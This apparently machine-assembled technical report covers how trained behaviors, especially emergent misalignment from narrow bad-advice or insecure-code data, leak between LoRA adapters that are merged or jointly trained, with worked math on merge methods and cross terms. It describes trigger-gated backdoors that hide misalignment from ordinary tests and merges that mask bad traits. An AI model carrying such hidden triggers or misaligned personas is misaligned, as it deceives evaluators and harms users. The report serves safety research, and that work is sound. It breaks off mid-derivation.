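# Behavior leaking between adapters trained together or merged into one model

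## Adapters, merging and what counts as a leak

An adapter is a small set of added weights that gives a language model a skill, a style or a persona and leaves the underlying model unchanged. Adapters take little compute to train and little space to store, so people accumulate many for the same model and want to combine them. Some people switch between adapters as needed, while others train several at once or merge finished ones by adding them together into a single model. Any of these can have side effects. This report covers leaking, in which a behavior trained into one adapter appears where nobody trained it.

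Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, merged an adapter trained on bad medical advice with a second adapter, then asked the merged model about non-medical topics, such as how to make money quickly or deal with a difficult spouse. The medical training data consists of answers to health questions that recommend harmful actions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the public version has 7,049 examples, with a matching set of good advice as a control. The original model gives no misaligned answers to the general questions, so the test is whether the merged model does.

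How much misalignment survives merging depends heavily on the partner adapter. An equal mix of the medical adapter and one trained on risky financial advice, which also causes broad misalignment, was misaligned at 95% of the two adapters' average rate. With a benign partner, an equal mix was misaligned at 1% of the medical adapter's own rate. The marriage question is a cleaner test than the one about quick money, because a finance adapter that gives reckless answers about quick money may only be doing what it was trained to do. The questions Zhou and Rodolà wrote to test that adapter in its own domain include almost the same one, asked by a financial advisor.

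### The frozen model and the adapter

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller and narrower set of examples. In full fine-tuning every weight can move, so each new task produces another model as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoided that cost by freezing the original weights and training only a compact correction to them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is now the commonest kind of adapter. For one weight matrix it works like this:

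W = W₀ + ΔW = W₀ + BA

W₀ belongs to the base model, the trained model to which adapters attach. It has d rows and k columns, and training never touches it. B has d rows and only r columns; A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is much smaller than d or k. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix ΔW of the same size as W₀, but one that can change the layer's output in at most r independent directions. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter at first does nothing. An input x then produces W₀x + BAx, which is the old output plus a correction. (Implementations also multiply the correction by a fixed constant.)

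Hu and colleagues used GPT-3 as their large example. Its layers are 12,288 numbers wide, and a square matrix of that width holds 150,994,944 weights. A rank-4 adapter for that matrix has 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 weights, or one for every 1,536 in the matrix. A rank-32 adapter, a common choice in the misalignment experiments, has 786,432. By adapting only some of the matrices at rank 4, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. One copy of GPT-3 with adapters for a hundred tasks then takes up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

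### Swapping, merging and training together

In swapping, a server keeps one base model in memory and attaches the right adapter for each request. The operator can add BA to W₀ for speed and subtract it before switching adapters, or keep the adapters separate and choose one per request.

Merging combines two or more weight changes by arithmetic after training is finished. Every prompt then runs through the combined result.

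In joint training, several adapters, tasks or personas are active in the same model, or update it, while the model is still learning. Each can then affect what the others learn, and no arithmetic on finished adapters can reproduce that effect. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared an adapter trained on bad data from four domains at once with the sum of four separately trained adapters. The jointly trained adapter moved the model further toward misaligned answers, but the difference was well below the threshold Nadaf had set in advance.

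When adapters are swapped on a frozen base model, switching one off restores the original model exactly. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) disables its adapter to get the untouched reference model that its training method needs for comparison. Suppose one adapter learned bad medical advice and another learned to write legal summaries, each trained separately on the same frozen base. A request for a legal summary runs through W₀ + B₂A₂, which doesn't include the medical adapter, B₁A₁, so that adapter cannot affect the answer. Folding an adapter into the base and subtracting it later can leave a small rounding error, which keeping it separate avoids. Text written under one adapter can also reach another in a prompt, but that is ordinary input and doesn't change the weights.

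Behavior can leak between adapters in three ways. First, the adapters may share active weights because somebody merged them or trained them together. Second, the base model may have changed. If an operator permanently folds the medical adapter into the model and then attaches the legal one, requests run through W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, and the supposedly frozen base already carries the bad medical advice. Third, a single adapter may generalize to prompts outside its training, so a medical adapter can give bad marriage advice before anyone merges it. One explanation is that an adapter pushes the model in much the same direction whatever the prompt. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), adapters kept 88% of their effect on traits when only the part of the push common to all prompts remained.

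A leak, then, occurs when a trained behavior appears in an adapter, merged model, persona or prompt for which it was not trained. Because the behavior must be trained, this definition excludes some other effects of merging. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes merged models that begin to emit reasoning text, and attributes this to conflicts between adapters that activate a tendency already latent in pretrained models. This is interference rather than a leak. It may be just as unwelcome, but checking the adapters for a bad trait would not be the way to predict it.

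### How merging works

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe merging as a mainstream part of language model development. Their survey covers its use for combining specialist skills, transferring abilities between languages, adjusting safety behavior and pooling models trained by separate parties. Toolkits such as MergeKit let people with little expertise in the algorithms use the standard methods, and merged models have reached the top of public leaderboards. The models being merged nearly always come from the same base model. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so models that share a base usually stay close enough for an average of their weights to work. Averaging two networks trained separately from scratch typically produces a useless model, because the same position in each network has a different function.

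The simplest recipe is linear mixing:

ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ)ΔW₁ + λΔW₂

The mixing weight λ is the share given to the second adapter, so the merged weight change is (1 − λ)ΔW₁ + λΔW₂. At λ = 0 only the first adapter acts, at λ = 1 only the second, and at λ = 0.5 each contributes half its weight change. In their main experiments, Zhou and Rodolà first rescaled the second adapter to match the first in size, since otherwise a "10% share" of a very large weight change could outweigh the other adapter's contribution. Much of the merging literature instead uses λ for a single factor that scales the whole sum, λ(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂). The two formulas agree only at λ = 0.5.

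Plain averaging has an obvious weakness. A weight that matters a great deal to one adapter gets averaged with a negligible change from another, or with a change in the opposite direction, and shrinks. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, addressed this with a procedure that runs as follows:

1. Trim each weight change, keeping only its largest entries (the top 20% in the default recipe) and setting the rest to zero.
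2. For each position in the matrix, add up the positive changes and the negative ones separately, and choose the sign with the larger total.
3. Average only the entries that have the chosen sign, ignoring zeros, then scale the result and add it to the base model.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, which randomly drops entries from the weight changes before merging. It sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p, which keeps every entry's expected value the same. Another merge rule, such as a linear mix, then combines the resulting changes. Yu and colleagues found that they could drop 90% of the entries, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of the trained skill. Without the rescaling, dropping only 30 or 40% did noticeable damage.

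If one adapter raises a weight by 0.002 and another lowers it by 0.0005, an equal linear mix raises it by 0.00075. TIES raises it by the full 0.002, provided that change survives trimming, because the positive change is larger and TIES discards the negative one. Before mixing, DARE with p = 0.9 sets the 0.002 to zero with 90% probability and otherwise scales it up to 0.02. None of these formulas accounts for how a weight change affects behavior, so they treat a tendency to give dangerous advice the same way as skill at algebra.

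### Emergent misalignment, backdoors and out-of-context generalization

Emergent misalignment is the broad harmful behavior that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and the model then suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Presenting the same code as material for a security course largely removed the effect, so the code alone does not explain it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives the strictest working definition. Fine-tuning must have caused the increase in harmful behavior, both the prompt and the harmful content must lie outside the training domain, and the change must not be mere loss of ability. This excludes a medical adapter that gives more bad medical advice and a damaged model that gets its facts wrong.

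Even a single adapter of rank 1, which is very small, can produce the effect, but the effect is not universal. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured the average shift toward eight kinds of bad behavior, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst attainable. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565. The two newest models scored far lower, with Gemma-4-31B at 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B at 0.001. Qwen3.8-27B may have scored so low because it has an unusual architecture and the adapters left a central component of 48 of its 64 layers untouched. Most of the merging experiments use older models, chiefly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, so their rates may not carry over to newer ones.

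A backdoor is a behavior trained to appear only when a cue, the trigger, is in the prompt. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice in which every prompt included an instruction to answer inside a pair of formatting tags. With that instruction present, a Qwen model gave misaligned answers to 22.8% of general questions. Without it the rate was zero, so ordinary tests, which would not include the instruction, would have missed the misalignment.

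In out-of-context generalization, a model acts on something its training data implied but the prompt does not mention. Saxena describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models on harmless facts about Hitler, tied to a formatting trigger and mixed with ordinary data that made up 97% of the training set. The models became broadly misaligned when the trigger was present, although no training example showed harmful behavior.

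### How researchers measure a trait

Researchers measure a trait by asking a model the same open-ended questions many times and having a second model, the judge, grade the answers. Saxena sampled 50 answers to each of eight questions, or 400 per condition. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and answers that scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence counted as misaligned. The share of answers showing the trait is called the in-domain rate when the questions are on the topic of the training data, and the out-of-domain rate when they are on other topics. Zhou and Rodolà measured both with matched pairs of questions, such as a general question about being bored and one about being bored in a hospital. Retention is the rate after merging divided by the rate before, so a fall from 40% to 10% is 25% retention. When both adapters have the trait,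 Zhou and Rodolà divide instead by the average of the two adapters' rates, weighted by each one's share in the mix.

The coherence score is needed because judges also give nonsense low marks for alignment. Nadaf pushed a model's internal activity step by step toward a reckless persona. At one strength, 98% of the answers were coherent and 45% were misaligned. At a higher strength, the average alignment score fell to 7 out of 100, but fewer than 5% of the answers still made sense. Merging can damage a model too, so a minimum coherence score matters there as well. However, a rate computed over only the coherent answers may describe a small, unusual subset. Some studies exclude other answers too. For example, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also drops answers that consist of code or recipes in experiments whose training data contained them.

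Misalignment rates can depend heavily on the judge and the cutoff. Nadaf's judge used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so a rate with a cutoff at 30 mostly counted how often the judge gave one particular score. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored the same answers with different judges and different rules for scores exactly on the cutoff, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

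Comparisons within one study hold up much better. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a recount of 509,453 scored answers at five cutoffs from 20 to 40, and at each cutoff the direction of the effect stayed the same in over 96% of runs. Zhou and Rodolà also varied their cutoffs, and the gap between narrow and broad misalignment did not significantly reverse in any of their 28 comparisons. As a small but reassuring check, they had one person grade 62 of the answers, and that person agreed with the judge on 90% of them.

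The choice of questions matters at least as much. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. Domingues and colleagues compared the eight-question rate with their own profile of eight behaviors across 104 adapters. The rate tracked the overall size of the change fairly well but was poor at showing which behaviors had changed. Adapters trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions, on average, although their tendency to discriminate had risen by 0.18 on the benchmark's scale. A merged model that passes the eight questions may still have picked up behavior from the adapters merged into it.

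Researchers can also mistake other misalignment for a leak. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and separately on toilet humor. Neither is malicious, but the models gave misaligned answers 5.88% and 4.52% of the time, respectively. To attribute a 5% rate in a merged model to a leak from the medical adapter, researchers first need the rate for a merge with an adapter trained on strange but non-malicious data.

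## What happens when two adapters' weights are added together

Suppose somebody adds an adapter trained on medical questions to one trained on legal questions, then gives the merged model a legal prompt. Let x be the list of numbers that reaches some layer as the model processes that prompt. At full strength, the two adapters add this to the layer's output:

(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)x = B₁(A₁x) + B₂(A₂x)

The legal term, B₂(A₂x), is what the legal adapter would contribute alone. The medical term comes along with it. A₁x is a list of r numbers, one for each row of A₁, and each number depends on how far x extends in the direction of that row. B₁ turns those numbers into a push on the output. The medical adapter therefore leaves a legal prompt alone only if A₁x is close to zero, which requires x to be nearly perpendicular to every row of A₁. (B₁ could also cancel a nonzero A₁x, but only if some of its columns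 are redundant.)

Ordinary training doesn't push the medical adapter's contribution on legal prompts toward zero. The adapter trains only on medical prompts, so its training loss is the same whatever it does to legal ones. If inputs and the rows of A were random, the contribution would tend to be small, because in a layer 4,096 numbers wide only about 4% of an input's length would lie along eight rows. But prompts to the same chat model share a language, a template and much else, and training can turn the rows of A toward these shared features. Mixing the two adapters equally halves the medical adapter's contribution but doesn't remove it.

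### From one layer to a whole model

Within one layer the two contributions simply add. Across layers they don't, even in a model with no nonlinear parts. Let W be one layer and V the next, with each adapter changing both:

(V + ΔV₁ + ΔV₂)(W + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂)x

Multiplying this out produces two terms, ΔV₁ΔW₂x and ΔV₂ΔW₁x, that don't exist when either adapter runs alone. In each, one adapter's change to the upper layer acts on the other adapter's change to the lower layer.

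Real models also have nonlinear steps between layers. Suppose a unit outputs zero until its input passes 1, then outputs the excess. If each adapter raises the input from 0 to 0.6, neither changes the unit's output alone. Together they raise the input to 1.2 and the unit outputs 0.2, an effect that testing each adapter separately would not reveal.

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured these interactions in Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters and in Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each adapter alone at several strengths, recorded how it shifted the model's scores for possible next tokens, and added the two adapters' shifts to predict the merged model's shift. Their interaction ratio is the prediction error divided by the merged model's total shift from the base model. The ratio was only 0.1 to 0.5% when they combined a coding adapter with a random weight change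 of matched size. Trained adapters interacted more. On coding prompts in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 2.5% for coding plus math and 8.5% for coding plus safety.

The ratio depends on the prompt as well as the pair. On math prompts, the difference between those two pairs disappeared. Among nine other pairs, the highest ratio was 38.7%. This was for a safety adapter and a translation adapter on summarization prompts, a task neither adapter had learned.

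Formatting mattered even more. With plain coding prompts, the gap between the two original pairs was 6.9 points. When Zhu and colleagues wrapped the same prompts in the instruction template used to train the adapters, the gap shrank to 0.3. With a chat template that wasn't used in training, it was 12.5. Follow-up work attributes the drop to the ratio's denominator, because the training template makes each adapter's own effect so strong that the interaction becomes a small share of the total. Anyone who tests a merge only in its training format could easily miss the interaction. The main measurement covers only the first token of an answer, but a check over longer reference answers still found a gap of 3.7 points on code.

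A ratio of zero would not rule out a leak. The medical adapter alone might make legal answers more reckless, and the merged model might show that shift plus the legal adapter's own. The effects would then be perfectly additive, but the medical adapter would still be making legal answers more reckless.

### Weight disentanglement

A stricter condition does rule this out. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call it weight disentanglement. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on input x, θ₀ for the base weights, τ₁ and τ₂ for two weight changes, and α₁ and α₂ for the strengths at which somebody adds them. The two tasks must have no inputs in common. The weight changes are disentangled if f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) equals

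- f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) when x is an input for task 1,
- f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂) when x is an input for task 2,
- f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to neither.

Disentanglement means that each adapter's weight change affects the model only on that adapter's own inputs. This is a different requirement from additivity. If a model's output were exactly linear in its weights, the effects of two adapters would always add, but each could still affect every prompt. *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging* (2026) still uses this definition, and it has to set disentanglement as a separate goal even though it assumes approximate linearity.

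Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested for disentanglement in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, using eight image-classification tasks such as recognizing car models and handwritten digits. For each pair of tasks, they measured how often the merged model's predictions on task 1 inputs differed from those of the model with τ₁ alone, did the same for task 2 with τ₂, and added the two rates to get the disentanglement error. This error was small near the base weights and grew once both strengths passed 1. This fits the common experience that merges work best with weight changes scaled down.

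Disentanglement was far from complete. With all eight weight changes added, the smallest model kept 76.5% of the accuracy of eight separately fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning a linearized version of the model, whose outputs change linearly with its weights, raised that to 85.4%. Randomly initialized networks showed no disentanglement, so it seems to come from pretraining.

The third line of the definition matters most for leaks, but the disentanglement error doesn't measure it. The error is computed only on inputs from the two tasks, so a merge of medical and legal adapters could have zero error and still give bad marriage advice. A medical adapter with emergent misalignment violates the third line even before it is merged. The requirement that tasks share no inputs is also much easier to meet with photographs of cars and digits than with chat, where a question about suing a doctor is both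 medical and legal.

### Averaging factors instead of products

So far, merging has meant adding the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂. Averaging the Bs, averaging the As and multiplying the results gives a different model. People may merge this way because an adapter file stores B and A separately.

A two-by-two example shows the difference. Let B₁ be the column (1, 0) and A₁ the row (1, 0), so adapter 1 passes the first input to the first output. Let B₂ be the column (0, 1) and A₂ the row (0, 1), so adapter 2 passes the second input to the second output. The two adapters share no inputs or outputs.

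| | First output from first input | First output from second input | Second output from first input | Second output from second input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the products | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Product of the averages | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Averaging the products keeps the adapters separate at half strength. Averaging the factors first halves each adapter again, and it carries the first input into the second output and the second input into the first. The algebra shows where these entries come from:

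½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) + ¼(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last bracket holds the cross terms. B₁A₂ joins the input side of one adapter to the output side of the other, a combination that nobody trained. The cross terms also depend partly on the arbitrary way each adapter is split into B and A. Reversing the sign of every number in both B₁ and A₁ leaves B₁A₁ unchanged but reverses the sign of both cross terms.

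Cross terms let behavior leak in a way that the opening equation did not allow. Suppose A₁x is zero for legal prompts, so the medical adapter does nothing to them. The cross term B₁A₂x is generally not zero, because A₂ learned to respond to legal prompts and B₁ maps that response onto the medical adapter's output directions. If one of those directions makes answers more reckless, legal answers now shift along it.

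Factor averaging is common. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to personalize a model from a user's choices between pairs of answers. It also appears in federated learning, where many parties train adapters on private data and a server combines them; *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls the resulting cross products "chimeric". *Mostly Reading* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) points out that PEFT, a widely used adapter library, has a linear merge that multiplies each factor by the square root of its merge weight. In the example above, this gives 0.5 in all four positions, so each adapter enters at the intended half strength, but the cross terms are just as large. PEFT's concatenation option avoids the cross terms.

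Estimates of how much cross terms hurt performance vary widely. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that merging the factors separately typically lowered performance by over 10% on average, compared with merging the products. Pulici and colleagues trained one adapter on each of 150 Wikipedia articles and merged them in groups, keeping each adapter's own term at the same strength under both methods. They found that cross terms did not measurably lower performance, and factor merging sometimes did slightly better. They guess, but have not tested, that document adapters are similar enough for a cross term to repeat part of what every adapter already does. Both comparisons measured task performance, not unwanted traits.

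The lost strength can also mislead people. The first merging code that Pulici and colleagues wrote divided each factor by the number of adapters instead of by its square root, so in a merge of 32 adapters each one entered at 1/1,024 of its trained size instead of 1/32. Scores fell steadily as the groups grew, from 82% of the separate adapters' performance with four documents to 62% with 32, and the team at first thought merging itself caused the decline. For the same reason, a bad trait could seem to vanish in a merge and return once someone fixes the scaling.

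### Why a small cosine proves little

Before merging two adapters, people often check the cosine between their weight changes. This treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and compares the directions of the lists, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning perpendicular. Intuitively, perpendicular weight changes should not interfere with each other.

Two adapters' weight changes can have a cosine of zero and still push the output in the same direction. For example, suppose two rank-one adapters are ΔW₁ = b·a₁ᵀ and ΔW₂ = b·a₂ᵀ, where a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular and all three vectors have length 1. (The small T turns a column into a row.) ΔW₁ responds to inputs along a₁ and ΔW₂ to inputs along a₂, but both push the output along b. With a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and b = (0, 1), ΔW₁ has a single 1 at the bottom left and ΔW₂ has a single 1 at the bottom right. No position is nonzero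 in both matrices, so their cosine is zero. When the adapters are added together, an input of (1, 1) gets a push of (0, 2), twice what either adapter gives alone. If a push along b makes answers more reckless, this example represents two adapters that learned the same bad habit from different subjects.

A better check multiplies the matrices:

ΔW₁ᵀΔW₂ = a₁(bᵀb)a₂ᵀ = a₁a₂ᵀ

In the example, the product has a single 1 at the top right and zeros elsewhere. Its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 1, the largest possible value for adapters of this size. The cosine is zero despite the overlap because its numerator sums only the product's diagonal entries, which are all zero. *LILAC* (Lupaşcu, Ripa and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generators, gives this norm as the established measure of interference between adapters.

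The norm also fails to detect leakage when a medical adapter and a legal adapter respond to the same inputs but their outputs are perpendicular. The norm is then zero, even though the medical adapter still acts on every legal prompt.

Pulici and colleagues measured the cosine for all 11,175 pairs of 150 document adapters and found a mean of 0.0066, with no pair above 0.013. They explain that such low values cannot show that the adapters learned different things, because two adapters given exactly the same training signal could also look almost perpendicular. LoRA adapters start with different random numbers in A. If A stays near its starting point, each adapter captures the signal only through its own random set of input directions, and the expected cosine is about the rank divided by the input width, or 8/4,096 ≈ 0.002 for most of the matrices in their model. The two adapters then resemble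 the b·a₁ᵀ and b·a₂ᵀ pair, which produce the same output change in response to different inputs. The observed mean is nearly four times the value expected on this basis for the whole model, 0.0018, which suggests that training had turned the A matrices toward input directions the adapters share.

Pulici and colleagues tested each adapter with its article in the prompt, and also with fill-in-the-blank questions that had to be answered from memory. With the article in the prompt, a random adapter trained on a different article gave 82% of the right adapter's improvement over the base model. From memory it gave 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Although the adapters were nearly perpendicular, they had all learned the same general skill of extracting answers from a text, and each had also learned the facts in its own article.

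Merges of 16 or more adapters kept 87 to 89% of the improvement in reading but only 12 to 16% of the improvement in recall. This is consistent with the arithmetic of averaging. In an average of N adapters, a change unique to one adapter shrinks to 1/N of its size, while a change they all share keeps its full size. Averaging many adapters may therefore fail to dilute a bad trait if they share it.

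Direct measurements also find that adapters' output directions overlap. The overlap between the document adapters averaged 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.051 for random directions. Lupaşcu and colleagues measured overlap between image-generator adapters, each trained to depict a particular person, and found 0.106, compared with 0.020 by chance. Their remedy is to add people to the picture one at a time, with only one adapter active at each step, instead of merging the adapters.

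In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested whether forcing the overlap to zero would help. They merged image adapters for 30 concepts in pairs and randomly assigned each position in a layer's output to at most one of the two adapters. This made the adapters' contributions to the output exactly perpendicular for any input and the norm of ΔW₁ᵀΔW₂ zero. Since this method discards half of each adapter's output, they also ran a control that discarded half at random and let the remainders overlap.

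Strict orthogonality brought no visible benefit. When five raters chose which image better represented both concepts, they split almost evenly between the orthogonal version and the control, 52.7% to 47.3%. They preferred a plain sum to the orthogonal version 81.3% of the time. Much of that preference probably reflects image quality, which suffered whenever the method discarded output, so the near tie with the control is more informative. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some interference improves the images. A plausible reason orthogonality didn't help is that even if two adapters change separate positions in one layer's output, the next layer combines all the positions.

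This doesn't refute every use of orthogonality. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) attributes disentanglement to specialization, in which each task relies on its own features, and treats orthogonality as a geometric consequence of specialization. Its method encourages orthogonal weight changes during fine-tuning, when the model can still adjust to the constraint, whereas Zhang and colleagues imposed orthogonality on finished adapters. But if both specialization and random starting points produce orthogonality, finding it in two downloaded adapters is weak evidence that they are specialized.

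### The case for simple summation

Adding adapters works much better than its failure modes alone would suggest. The interaction ratios of 2.5% and 8.5% mean that most of those merged models' behavior on coding prompts was close to additive.

In *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation*, Cao, Truong and Lizarraga (2025) trained adapters for math, medicine and finance on GPT-2 Small, an old model with 117 million parameters. They compared sums of these adapters with a single adapter trained on the pooled data, using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Compared with pooled training, perplexity was 9.10% lower for math plus medicine, 4.54% higher for math plus finance, 27.56% higher for finance plus medicine, and 49.67% higher for all three. Across the pairs, the change in perplexity rose almost linearly with the typical size of the cosines between the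 two adapters' weights.

Three points are weak evidence for a trend. Pulici and colleagues merged 200 pairs of document adapters and found no relation between distance in weight space and the change in accuracy. The change was small anyway, with averages for the four groups of pairs ranging from a loss of 0.016 to a gain of 0.001. They used a version of TIES rather than a plain sum, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other, but 200 pairs are stronger evidence than three. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that simple summaries of the weights did not predict interactions in held-out pairs.

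Adding adapters sometimes seems to fail because the summed update is too strong or an adapter is defective. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) merged four adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A naive merge cut accuracy on a set of school math problems from 0.707 to 0.603. Multiplying the sum by 0.5 restored accuracy to 0.705, and the TIES merging method reached 0.712. Including a defective adapter roughly doubled the naive merge's accuracy loss, from 10.5 to 21.7 points.

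A scaled sum is therefore a reasonable first attempt at a model that does both math and medicine. But these experiments test only whether the wanted skills survive, not which other behaviors carry over, and a merged model can keep its math score while its answers about marriage get worse.

### Does merging revive suppressed reasoning?

*Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* claims that merging can bring back a behavior that one of the adapters had suppressed. The researchers trained two adapters on Qwen3-14B, a model built to write out its reasoning. They trained one through continued pretraining on medical text and the other to follow instructions. They then merged the two linearly, with λ as the medical adapter's share.

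Some prompts forbade any reasoning in the answer, and the study counted reasoning markers, such as "Step 1", that appeared anyway. In its main result, merging the adapters increased these markers 3- to 15-fold compared with using the instruction adapter alone.

That ratio compares two adapters acting separately rather than a mixture of them, because the study defines the "merged" model in the numerator as the one at λ = 1, where only the medical adapter acts. At most, the ratio shows that an adapter trained to follow instructions suppresses reasoning better than one trained on medical text.

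Readers also cannot recompute the figure. The study reports that it holds across eight model families and cites an appendix table for the results, but it describes the eight-family experiment as run without any fine-tuning, and the table appears to list those unmodified models. In that table, Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the model that received the adapters, wrote reasoning markers in 64 to 72% of its answers under the strictest prohibition, with no adapter attached. If the larger model behaves similarly, weakening the adapter that suppresses reasoning would be enough to produce reasoning traces in a mixture, even without a conflict between adapters.

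Another doubt, acknowledged in the study, is that both adapters were trained on a community collection that may contain reasoning traces. If it does, the medical adapter may have learned to produce them, and their appearance in the merged model would be an ordinary leak rather than the revival of a latent behavior.

In the same study, blocking a single direction in a distilled DeepSeek model's output scores cut violations of the no-reasoning rule from over 80% to under 35%. This is good evidence that the direction matters for reasoning traces, but not that merging activates it.

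The claim may still have merit. The study reports that as the medical share rises, traces appear and performance does not decline smoothly, and that a second set of adapters shows the same trend. A fair test would compare an equal mix with the base model and with the medical and instruction adapters each applied alone at half strength. If the mix produced clearly more traces than expected from the adapters' separate effects, their interaction would be responsible.

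## Why a narrowly trained adapter changes answers to unrelated prompts

Emergent misalignment is the simplest case of a habit learned on one subject spreading to others, because it needs only one adapter. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 using 6,000 answers to ordinary programming requests. The code in these answers had security holes that the text never mentioned. After training on this data through a rank-32 adapter, one of their open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, gave misaligned answers to 4.7% of general questions, compared with about 20% for GPT-4o. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* repeated the experiment and measured 6.6%, with a margin of error that includes the original figure.

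Insecure code is awkward for this research because models trained on it often answer general questions with code. Later in 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues released cleaner datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and showed that training very small adapters on them was enough to cause misaligned answers to general questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the smallest version, a single rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and trained it on the financial advice. Like Turner's group, they found that misaligned answers rose sharply.

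Turner's group also reported that misalignment began suddenly during training, when the adapter's weights turned in a new direction. Rao and colleagues saw an abrupt turn at about step 200, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. In later rounds of training, the weights turned many times, whether the model was getting better or worse. The misaligned behavior has therefore replicated better than its link to a turn in the weights.

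### How much different datasets share

If one tiny adapter can misalign a model, different bad datasets may all push the model the same way. Anna Soligo and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 using activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. They averaged the activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned answers, which gave a direction in the space of activations. Adding this direction to a model's activations could induce misalignment, and removing it could reduce misalignment. Directions from models trained on different datasets were similar, mostly with cosines above 0.8.

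The original comparison used datasets that resemble each other. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) extended it to less similar ones. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, close to the earlier results, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. The format of the data explains part of this difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as programming exercises and trained a Qwen model on it, the new direction had a cosine of only 0.46 with the direction from the original advice.

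Trying to repair one model by removing another model's direction can make it worse. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction from its activations cut that to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%.

Even the high cosines may exaggerate the overlap. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so two unrelated differences can line up because both lie mostly along those high-variance directions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* corrects for this by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest cosine among six pairs was 0.27, between medical advice and insecure code. Separate training runs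 on the same insecure code gave cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the low figures. The two studies' results differ on whether medical advice and insecure code overlap at all, perhaps because they used different models and measures. Both sets of results contradict the idea of a single universal direction.

A model's own misaligned direction causes some of its misalignment, but not all of it. In a fully fine-tuned model with a misalignment rate of 21.4%, removing the direction in the most effective group of layers lowered the rate to 9.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. In the same study, pushing a 7-billion-parameter model's activations away from the misaligned direction while training it on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 24% to 50%. Training apparently compensated for the push by moving the model further in the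 misaligned direction.

Partial overlap between adapters is still enough to cause problems when they are merged. If a medical adapter and a financial adapter push activations in similar directions, their effects reinforce each other when added together. This may be why an equal mix of two such adapters kept 95% of their misalignment.

### Why a broad solution can be easier to learn

An adapter that gives bad advice about everything can fit the medical data as well as one that gives bad advice only about medicine. The arithmetic of a small adapter is one reason to expect the broader behavior.

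A rank-1 adapter, ΔW = b·aᵀ, pushes the output along b with strength a·x for an input x. Suppose every medical prompt has the input x = s + m, where s is common to all chat prompts and m is specific to medicine. Plain gradient descent changes a only by multiples of the training inputs. Apart from its random starting values, a therefore grows along s + m, which includes the shared part s.

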